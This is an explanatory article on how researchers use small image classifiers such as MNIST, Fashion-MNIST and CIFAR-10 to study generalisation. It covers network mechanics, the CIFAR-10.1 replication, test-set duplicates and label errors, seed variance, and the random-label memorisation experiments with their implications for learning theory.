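# Small image classifiers as models of neural network generalisation

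## What small image classifiers are and why researchers study them

A small image classifier is a neural network that assigns a low-resolution picture one label from a short, fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or ten kinds of clothing. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that start out random. Training changes them a little at a time until the network's answers match the labels on thousands of example pictures.

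By 1998, neural networks already misread fewer than one in a hundred isolated handwritten digits, so hardly anyone today trains a digit classifier to read digits. Researchers train them to study generalisation, the ability to predict correctly on data not seen in training. Large networks often generalise far better than classical theory suggests they should, and nobody has a full explanation. The same is true of small networks, which can be trained in seconds.

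### The image sets

MNIST is the oldest of the common image sets. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey values. The digits came from two collections of the US standards agency NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students, whose writing was messier. NIST had intended the first for training and the second for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two so that results would not depend on that split, and made sure that no one's writing appeared in both the training and test sets. A good test score therefore means that a network can recognise digits written by new people, though only people from the same two groups.

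The handwritten digits in MNIST are easy to classify. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values for each digit, gets 12 per cent of the test images wrong. A convolutional network from 1998 gets 0.95 per cent wrong, and a committee of 35 networks from 2012 gets 0.23 per cent wrong. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced *Fashion-MNIST*, a harder dataset in exactly the same format, made from the online retailer Zalando's product photographs of shirts, sneakers, bags and seven other categories. In their tests, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units correctly classified 87 per cent of the product images and about 97 per cent of the digits.

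Krizhevsky made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs, with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. The classes in CIFAR-10 are six animals and four kinds of vehicle. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over a hundred classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. An early convolutional network of Krizhevsky's misclassified 18 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 11 per cent when it also trained on altered copies of the training images.

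| Image set | One example | Numbers per example | Classes | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| MNIST-1D | a row of 40 points | 40 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

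The last row lists a deliberately smaller dataset. In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) criticised MNIST on three grounds. It barely separates good designs from crude ones, since logistic regression, a linear model, reached 94 per cent accuracy in his tests and every more elaborate model passed 99. Its 784 numbers per image slow down experiments that need many training runs. Researchers also cannot adjust it, because its images are scans with no settings for noise or position.

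A short program generates the MNIST-1D dataset. For each example, it starts from one of ten templates, each a row of 12 points that looks roughly like a digit when plotted. It pads the row with extra points, shifts and rescales the pattern, adds noise and a slope, and reduces the result to 40 numbers. Logistic regression reached 32 per cent accuracy on these examples, a fully connected network 68, a convolutional network 94 and a human expert 96.

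### One image through a network

The simplest network in this research is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. *Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds an MLP with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 256 units and ten outputs for Fashion-MNIST, and the same network works for digits.

An image of a badly written 3 has 28 rows of 28 pixels, which laid end to end give 784 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each of the 256 hidden units has its own weight for every pixel. The unit multiplies each pixel by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. These outputs are the layer's activations, and together they form the network's representation of the image. Ten output units, one per digit, then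 each take a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers call these ten raw scores logits.

The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of class k, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_9)).

Suppose the logit is 2 for the digit 3, 3 for the digit 8, and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials are 7.4, 20.1 and eight 1s, which add up to 35.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a probability of 0.21 for the 3, 0.57 for the 8, and about 0.03 for each other digit, so the network wrongly classifies the image as an 8.

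Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, measures how wrong the network's prediction is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, here −ln 0.21, or about 1.56. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives the correct label a probability of 1 has a loss of 0.

Training lowers this loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. That gives −0.79 for the 3, +0.57 for the 8 and +0.03 for each of the rest. SGD multiplies each weight's derivative by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the bias of the 3 goes up by 0.079 and the bias of the 8 goes down by 0.057, while each weight that connects a hidden unit to the 3 goes up by 0.079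 times that unit's activation. The chain rule gives the derivatives for the first layer, where the weights of blank pixels don't change because a blank pixel contributes nothing to the sum. In practice, SGD averages these changes over a random batch of images before it updates the weights. With batches of 256, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST images, called an epoch, takes 235 steps.

Unlike an MLP, a convolutional network (CNN) has built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. It slides small filters, perhaps 5 by 5 pixels each, across the image. Each filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, so one that responds to a slanted stroke in one corner responds to it everywhere. Greydanus showed how much the CNN depends on knowing which inputs are neighbours by putting the 40 points of every MNIST-1D example into the same scrambled order. The MLP's accuracy stayed at 68 per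 cent, while the CNN's fell from 94 to 56. A ResNet is a deep CNN with shortcut connections, which add a block's input x to its output F(x). The block then only has to learn a correction to its input, and derivatives can travel back to the early layers along the shortcuts, which makes networks with dozens of layers practical to train.

### More weights than images

The 784-256-10 network has 784 × 256 = 200,704 weights in its first layer and 2,560 in its second. With 266 biases, it has 203,530 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is more than three for every training image in MNIST. Many experiments use far more. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) varied the width of an MLP to give it from about 6,500 to 36.8 million parameters. The largest MNIST network in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has 115 million,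 or about 1,900 per training image.

Researchers judge such a network by its training accuracy, which is the share of training images it classifies correctly, and its test accuracy, which is the share it classifies correctly among images kept out of training. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A 6.2-million-parameter network in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* misclassified 0.02 per cent of its training images and had a gap of 1.9 percentage points, so its test accuracy was about 98 per cent. The gap means little without the two accuracies, because an untrained network that classifies one image in ten correctly in both sets has a gap of zero.

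A network that fits every training example interpolates the training set. If the labels are correct, it could do this by learning what a 3 looks like or by memorising each training image, and its training accuracy would be the same. To help distinguish the two, researchers add label noise by replacing some fraction of the training labels with wrong or random ones. Nothing in an image of a 3 suggests the label "7", so a network that reproduces such labels across the mislabelled images has memorised them.

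Every training run also depends on chance, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. A random-number generator produces both, starting from a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights and usually classify some test images differently, so a small difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on how the field's views have changed, starts from the classical picture of fitting a curve to points. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through every point exactly, but it swings wildly between them, so its predictions there are poor. Learning theory made this intuition precise with the VC dimension, which for two classes is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the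 theory guarantees that the generalisation gap will stay below the square root of d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples.

For the 6.2-million-parameter network above, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* gives d as roughly 960 million. With n = 60,000, the square root is about 127. The gap can't exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. For the 115-million-parameter network, the same calculation gives nearly 600, but the measured gap was 2.1 percentage points, almost the same as the smaller network's.

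The measurements do not contradict the theory. As noted in the essay, the bound is an upper limit, and the measurements only show that it is far too high. But the bound does not explain why trained networks generalise. Networks of this kind can fit even random labels, so for any training set, some settings of the weights get every training image right and most test images wrong. SGD could in principle end at one of those settings, but on ordinary data it does not. Something about the network's design, the training procedure or the images must favour the settings that generalise, and most experiments on small classifiers are attempts to find out what.

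### Small networks as scientific models

Greydanus compares MNIST to the fruit fly. Geneticists learned a great deal about human heredity from flies, because flies breed in days and share much of the relevant biology with humans. Small classifiers and large models both have layers of units, are trained by gradient descent, and often have more parameters than training examples. Researchers can use a small network to explain a large one's behaviour if that behaviour depends only on these shared properties, but not if it depends on something only the large model has, such as training on language. Showing that a given finding transfers requires separate evidence.

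The first advantage of small image classifiers is that researchers can control the training data and settings, which they can't do with a finished commercial model. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) cut the CIFAR training sets to five sizes between 5,000 and 50,000 images and switched off weight decay, dropout and the other usual aids to generalisation to keep them from obscuring the effect of size.

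Greydanus also studied "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that, trained on their own, do as well as the full network or better. To find one, a researcher trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. Greydanus suspected that the surviving connections encode which inputs are neighbours. When he reversed every MNIST-1D signal, which keeps neighbours together, a ticket with 92 per cent of its weights removed still beat the full network. Scrambling the points, which separates neighbours, hurt the ticket much more. The surviving weights in its first layer were also adjacent more often than chance predicts. The work took two days. It is decent evidence about networks on MNIST-1D, but the blog version of *Scaling down Deep Learning* lists the check on large networks as still to do.

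Small image classifiers are also quick to train. Alex Cloud, an AI safety researcher, reports in *Omniscaling to MNIST* that he trained 256 MNIST models for 10 epochs in 15 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 0.06 seconds per model. This speed lets researchers repeat experiments many times. *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (2026) ran its MNIST comparisons on 100 seeds, whereas a study of large language models may be limited to one training run.

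Because small classifiers are fast to train, researchers can also use them to test an idea before paying for a larger experiment. Cloud and his colleagues wanted to know whether a network that acts as if it has forgotten something has really lost the information. They adjusted a digit classifier until its outputs almost matched those of a network that had never seen the digits 2 to 9. The adjusted classifier still relearned those digits much more easily than the network it imitated, so the information was still in its weights. The group then ran the more expensive experiment with language models and, by Cloud's account, got essentially the same result. This is one of three projects Cloud describes. He took part in all three and all three worked out, so they show that an MNIST test can correctly suggest how a larger experiment will turn out, but they provide little evidence of how often it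 does.

One reader of Cloud's post argues that MNIST is a poor place to start. If logistic regression nearly solves the task, the reader says, a network trained on it need not do anything interesting, and good ideas that only begin to work on harder problems will look like failures. The accuracy figures support the first point. The reader adds that slightly harder image sets also train in seconds, which weakens the case for MNIST but not for small experiments in general. Greydanus had the opposite problem, a method that did well on one small dataset but not on others. He had a program search for the best activation function, the rule that turns a unit's sum into its output, on MNIST-1D. The winner clearly beat the standard choices there but ranked near the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cloud says that MNIST results are never sufficient, and asks anyone who presents them as evidence for a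 method to give a concrete plan for using it on real systems and an argument that it would work there.

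## Collecting a second test set for CIFAR-10

Nearly every experiment on small classifiers measures test accuracy, so a fault in the test set would affect all of them. The measurement is unbiased only if nobody used the test images to design the network. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a vault until the analysis is over. Since 2009, CIFAR-10 researchers have instead measured new designs on the same 10,000 images, kept the ones that scored well and built on them.

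Suppose a researcher trains 100 equally good networks whose measured accuracies scatter by about 0.15 points around 94 per cent. The best will score about 94.4 per cent by luck. Choosing it raises accuracy on the test set by 0.4 points but doesn't improve accuracy on new images. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set, and a decade of such choices could account for much of the reported progress.

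### The new images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by collecting new test images from the same source as the old ones. CIFAR-10 is a hand-picked subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures grouped by roughly 75,000 search keywords. They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords in each class. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set made up mostly of ordinary airliners would have been a different task.

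One author then followed the written instructions given to the students who had labelled CIFAR-10 and picked about 9,000 candidates. Another author discarded the unclear ones. They drew about 2,000 images from the rest in the original keyword proportions and removed any near-copy of a CIFAR-10 image. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was final. Researchers now call this test set CIFAR-10.1.

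The group tested 30 published classifiers in 2018. The extended study, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, raised the number to 34. A selection shows the pattern:

| Classifier | Old test set (%) | New test set (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 6 → 5 |
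| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 → 30 |
| Random features, 32,000 filters | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |

All but the last are trained convolutional networks. The last uses patches cut from images as its filters and doesn't train them.

Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points, and ResNet-110 made more than twice as many errors as on the original test set. The ranking hardly changed, with no classifier moving more than four places. Most of the moves were among classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. For example, those ranked 12th to 16th on the new images are within half a percentage point of one another.

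### Chance, tuning or different images

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy,

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old kind of image) + (true accuracy on the old kind − true accuracy on the new kind) + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score).

"True accuracy" means accuracy on an unlimited supply of images. Tuning on the old test set would inflate the first bracket. A difference between the old and new images would change the middle bracket, and only chance affects the last.

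A drop of 8 points is too large to be explained by bad luck with the new images. If a network is right with probability p on each of n independently drawn images, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90 per cent accuracy, this is √(0.09/10,000) = 0.3 points for the old test set and √(0.09/2,000) = 0.67 points for the new one. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.3² + 0.67²), or about 0.73 points, and the drop is about eleven times that.

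To separate tuning from a change in the images, the group compared classifiers with one another. Later designs came after more rounds of trial and error on the same test images, so if tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more on new images. A plot of new accuracy against old would flatten out towards the top. Instead, the points lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

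Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponds to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. An increase from 93 to 97 per cent on the old set, for example, corresponds to an increase from 84.5 to 91.2 per cent on the new set.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any harder test set would produce one. A network near 100 per cent has little room to improve on easy images and more room on hard ones. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each network has a skill s and classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

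accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to a classifier's accuracies on two test sets therefore gives two numbers that are linear in s, and so linear in each other. The ranking of classifiers stays the same however much harder the second set is.

If the two test sets differ only in average difficulty, the model has one number to fit, the shift in accuracy on the Φ⁻¹ scale. A shift of 0.45 lowers 98.4 per cent to 95.5, 88.5 to 77.3 and 83.3 to 69.7. The measured values were 95.5, 77.5 and 67.9, so a uniformly harder test set roughly reproduces the drops in the table. The best network, a product of the most recent tuning, scores what the model predicts, whereas heavy overfitting would have made its score lower.

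As the group points out, overfitting might still have raised all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Another of their checks makes that unlikely for CIFAR-10. They split the 50,000 original training images into five parts and retrained three networks, each time testing on one part and training on the other four plus the old test set. The VGG network scored 93.5 to 94.0 per cent on the five parts, against 93.6 on the usual test images. If years of tuning had fitted its design to the usual test images, it should have done worse on the others. The check is imperfect because researchers had developed the networks with the original training images in the training set.

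Recht and colleagues suggest that heavy reuse of the test set did little harm because researchers mostly used it to check whether a design beat earlier ones, and because the designs were too similar for chance to create large differences between their scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues for the second explanation. The convolutional networks did share many of their errors on CIFAR-10, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

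The result has held up elsewhere. Kaggle, a company that runs prediction competitions, keeps part of the test data secret until a contest ends. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a follow-up study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public part. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, concludes from this history that overfitting was not the main problem with shared benchmarks. But reusing data can still cause overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for training settings and found some overfitting to the validation data in about 40 per cent of runs.

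### What was different about the images

The remaining explanation is that the images themselves differ, but nobody has identified how they differ for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the rest from 84.9 per cent to 85.1 and 85.4 per cent in two trials. This is a weak test because the original training set has 50,000 images. Nine graduate students also labelled the images in each test set that were hardest for the networks, and on average they did slightly better on the new ones. Each student saw only 115 new images, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

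ImageNet gave a clearer answer. This benchmark has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the group collected 10,000 new test images for it from the photo site Flickr. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, again along a line, this time with a slope of 1.11. To check the labels, the group had shown each candidate image to at least ten paid online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it belonged to the class. They then assembled three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

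| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 |
| 0.85 | −3.2 |
| 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contained correctly labelled images. Changing how clear an image had to be for inclusion shifted accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (2012) and similar networks.

The set in the top row is the actual replication, which the group had matched to the original ImageNet images, whose average was 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the match was less close than it looked. Votes from ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would select an image. An image that 60 per cent of people would select has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight or more votes out of ten. The raw Flickr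 pool held many such images, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered most of theirs out. A Flickr image with eight votes was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with eight to have got them by chance.

When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for ImageNet and 80.7 per cent for the replication. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Their correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, because its makers counted no votes. But one person's judgement that a blurry picture shows a cat is also noisy, so a similar bias could have made the CIFAR-10.1 images harder.

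### Copies and wrong labels

Another possible fault is that some CIFAR-10 test images aren't new to the network. While collecting their own set, Recht's group noticed about 800 original test images, 8 per cent of the total, that they would have rejected as near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images. Most networks classified almost all of them correctly. If a network with 93 per cent accuracy overall classified all of them correctly, its accuracy x on the remaining images follows from 0.93 = 0.92x + 0.08, which gives 92.4 per cent. The near-duplicates would then have inflated its score by about 0.6 points, far less than the 8-point drop.

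In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched for duplicates more systematically. They used a trained network's representations to find the most similar training image for each test image, and one person inspected the pairs. By their stricter count, 286 CIFAR-10 test images had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one within the test set. In CIFAR-100, 10 per cent of test images had duplicates. Such pairs also appear in research on which training images a network memorises.

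Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and tested six convolutional networks on the repaired sets. The average error rate rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The only change in ranking was between two networks that had been 0.01 points apart. But all six were large enough to memorise the whole training set, so the comparison can't show whether the duplicates put smaller networks at a disadvantage. Duplicates also seem to matter less for networks trained on far more data. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that near-duplicates barely affected the results of a large pre-trained image model.

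These figures also allow a rough check on CIFAR-10.1. ResNet-110 made no errors on the test images that had a duplicate in the training set. When new pictures replaced those images, its error rate rose from 5.26 to 5.77 per cent, or 51 more errors in 10,000 images. If nearly all of these errors were on the 325 or so new pictures, the network got about 16 per cent of them wrong, compared with 14.8 per cent on CIFAR-10.1. A second group choosing its own pictures from Tiny Images apparently also ended up with harder ones than those in the original test set.

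Some test images also have the wrong label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used trained networks to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. They found 15 errors in the MNIST test set, 54 in CIFAR-10, 585 in CIFAR-100 and 2,916 in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. The true numbers are probably higher, because the workers saw only flagged images.

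Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 come to about half a percentage point, which matters only when comparing very accurate networks. On MNIST, they could account for more than half of the errors made by the best committee of networks in the MNIST records, which gets 23 test images wrong.

Removing the bad labels left the rankings largely unchanged, but on the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the order. ResNet-18 was the worst of 34 ImageNet networks by the original labels and the best by the corrected ones. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks also learn the labellers' systematic mistakes, which raises their measured accuracy when the test labels contain the same mistakes. They saw the same trend among 13 CIFAR-10 networks, but with only 18 images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. The ImageNet result is based on 1,428 images, but a ResNet-50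 had proposed the corrections, which may favour networks of that family.

### Luck between training runs

Even with a perfect test set, two runs of the same training program give different scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured this variation by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

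To find out whether high-scoring runs had produced better networks, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best run on one half scored below average on the other. Training many networks and keeping the one with the highest test score therefore overfits the seed to the test set.

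Jordan explains the scatter by treating each image as a biased coin. If a share ε of all runs misclassifies an image, then each new run gets it wrong with probability ε, more or less independently of its other errors. The variance of the test accuracy is then the sum of ε(1 − ε) over all images, divided by n². Images that every run gets right contribute nothing, and the scatter comes from the ambiguous ones. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, just below the measured 0.149. The small excess is what real differences between the networks contribute. Since variances add, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), and Jordan's exact estimate is 0.033 points. (The same independence bears on how often two networks disagree, which comes up with random labels.)

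The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.149 × √2, or 0.21 points. Two equally good training methods, run once each, will therefore differ by 0.4 points or more about one time in twenty. Averaging over many seeds, which takes little compute for small networks, removes this noise but not the sampling error from the choice of test images, which all the runs share.

Seeds matter more in some other settings. After only 4 epochs of training, the real differences between networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. When Jordan adapted two language models to a small text task, the standard deviation was 2.08 points for BERT-large and 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. The differences also grew when the test images differed in kind from the training images. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard validation set and 0.257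 on a set of sketches.

### The line on other datasets

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The relation held across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. If one network generalises better than another in a small-image experiment, it will often remain the more accurate of the two after a moderate change in the images, although both accuracies will change.

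Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some of the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with effects such as noise and blur added, and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. They propose a theoretical model in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance (how the inputs vary together). When the correlation is weak, a classifier that scores well on the original test set may not rank well on the shifted one.

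Other apparent exceptions may come from using the line outside its range. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports two classifiers, trained on deliberately altered images, that scored 44 and 55 per cent on CIFAR-10.1, better than the line predicts. But Recht's group fitted the line to classifiers with at least 83 per cent accuracy on the old test set. If the line is extended downwards, it predicts that a classifier with 43 per cent accuracy on the old test set would score zero on the new one, although random guessing would get one image in ten right.

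## Training on random labels

CIFAR-10 classifiers generalise to newly collected pictures, though less well than their published scores suggest. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how readily standard networks memorise their training labels. They gave every training image a random label, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the networks as usual.

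### Six versions of CIFAR-10

The group trained networks on six versions of the dataset:

- **True labels:** the original images and labels.
- **Partially corrupted labels:** each image has a probability p of getting a label drawn at random from the ten classes.
- **Random labels:** every image gets a random label.
- **Shuffled pixels:** the same random rearrangement of pixels for every training and test image.
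- **Random pixels:** a different random rearrangement for each image.
- **Gaussian:** random numbers instead of pixels, with the same mean and variance as the original images.

The random labels stay fixed during training, so a network sees the same wrong answer for an image in every epoch.

Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception (a CNN that runs filters of different sizes side by side) and AlexNet (an older, simpler CNN), along with several MLPs. They chose the step size and its schedule for ordinary training and left them unchanged for the random labels. They also turned off the usual regularisers, which are meant to prevent overfitting: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

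| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels (%) | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

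All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and then did no better than guessing on the test set. For the small Inception, changing only the labels raised the generalisation gap from 14 to 90 percentage points.

Fitting random labels was not especially hard. The training loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor. The loss began to fall sooner for images of random pixels or Gaussian noise than for real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do, which makes it easier to give them different labels. With partially corrupted labels, the network still fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, but its test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the proportion of corrupted labels increased.

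On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of about 1.28 million random labels, again without retuning. With dropout and weight decay, it still fitted 91.18 per cent. Regularisers therefore don't reliably prevent memorisation, although the small AlexNet failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay. Regularisers also aren't needed for generalisation. The small Inception reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy on true labels without data augmentation or weight decay. Adding both raised this to 89.05 per cent, a useful gain but small compared with the difference between 85.75 per cent and guessing.

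### Why the guarantees become empty

The VC dimension gave a guarantee far too weak to be useful for large networks, possibly because it accounts for every function the weights could express, including many that SGD would never find. If SGD can reach only a small, simple subset of these functions, a guarantee based on that subset might still explain the small gap between training and test error. The random-label experiment tests this possibility directly because it trains networks with SGD.

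Rademacher complexity makes the argument precise. Take n images x_1 to x_n and two classes, written +1 and −1. Flip a fair coin for each image to get a random label σ_i, also +1 or −1. For a set H of classifiers, the Rademacher complexity is

R = average over the coin flips of [ max over h in H of (σ_1 h(x_1) + … + σ_n h(x_n)) / n ].

Each product σ_i h(x_i) is +1 if the classifier h matches the coin flip for image x_i and −1 if it doesn't. A classifier's score is the average of these products, so one that matches 60 per cent of the flips scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and one that matches all of them scores 1. R is the score of the best classifier in the set, averaged over many rounds of coin flips. It measures how well the set can fit noise on these particular images.

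A standard theorem says that, with high probability, every classifier in H satisfies

error on new images ≤ training error + R + a small term that shrinks as n grows.

If H can match only a few more coins than expected by chance, R is close to 0 and a low training error guarantees a low error on new images. But if SGD can fit whatever labels the coins produce, the maximum is 1 in every round, so R is 1. The theorem then limits the error on new images only to the training error plus 1, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Nobody can try all 2^50,000 labellings of the training set, but Zhang and colleagues drew their labels at random, so there is no reason to think they were unusually easy to fit.

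Uniform stability, a property of the training procedure, provides another kind of guarantee. If replacing one training example never changes the trained network's loss on any image by much, for any set of labels, including random ones, the generalisation gap must be small. On random labels the gap is 90 points, so the procedure can't be uniformly stable, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the true labels either.

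Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any outputs for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

The construction uses the same d weights in every hidden unit to turn each image into a single number, chosen so that no two images get the same one. The hidden units differ only in their thresholds, which sit just below each image's number. Suppose three images get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A unit outputs the amount by which the number exceeds its threshold, or zero. The first image then activates only the first unit, the second image activates two units, and the third activates all three. To make the outputs 7, 0 and 4, set the output weights one at a time:

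- 0.5 × w_1 = 7, so w_1 = 14.
- 1.5 × 14 + 0.5 × w_2 = 0, so w_2 = −42.
- 2.5 × 14 − 1.5 × 42 + 0.5 × w_3 = 4, so w_3 = 64.

Each new image adds one unit, whose weight can correct that image's output without changing the outputs for earlier images. An unseen image with the number 2.5 would get the output −14, far from its neighbours' outputs of 0 and 4. The proof shows that weights that memorise the labels exist, and the experiments show that SGD finds such weights in ordinary networks.

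### What does not follow

Neither this experiment nor the small measured gaps refute learning theory. Its theorems are conditional, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical analysis of the debate. If the set of classifiers is simple, the theorems guarantee a small gap for every possible source of images and labels. If the set isn't simple, they don't guarantee this, but the network may still generalise well on some sources, such as photographs with their true labels.

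The experiment also does not rule out generalisation guarantees that depend on the trained network or on the true labels. One family uses margins, which measure how far the correct class's score exceeds the others. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, such bounds are typically still too weak to be informative for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Some bounds based on compressing the trained network give useful numbers, but only because networks trained on real data turn out to be compressible, which itself needs explaining.

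A popular explanation is that SGD prefers the simplest of the many solutions that fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models whose weights start at zero, SGD ends at the solution with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They then fitted the MNIST training labels exactly with a model of this type, which had a test error of 1.2 per cent and a norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet filter halved the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm to 390. A small norm alone evidently doesn't predict which solution will generalise better.

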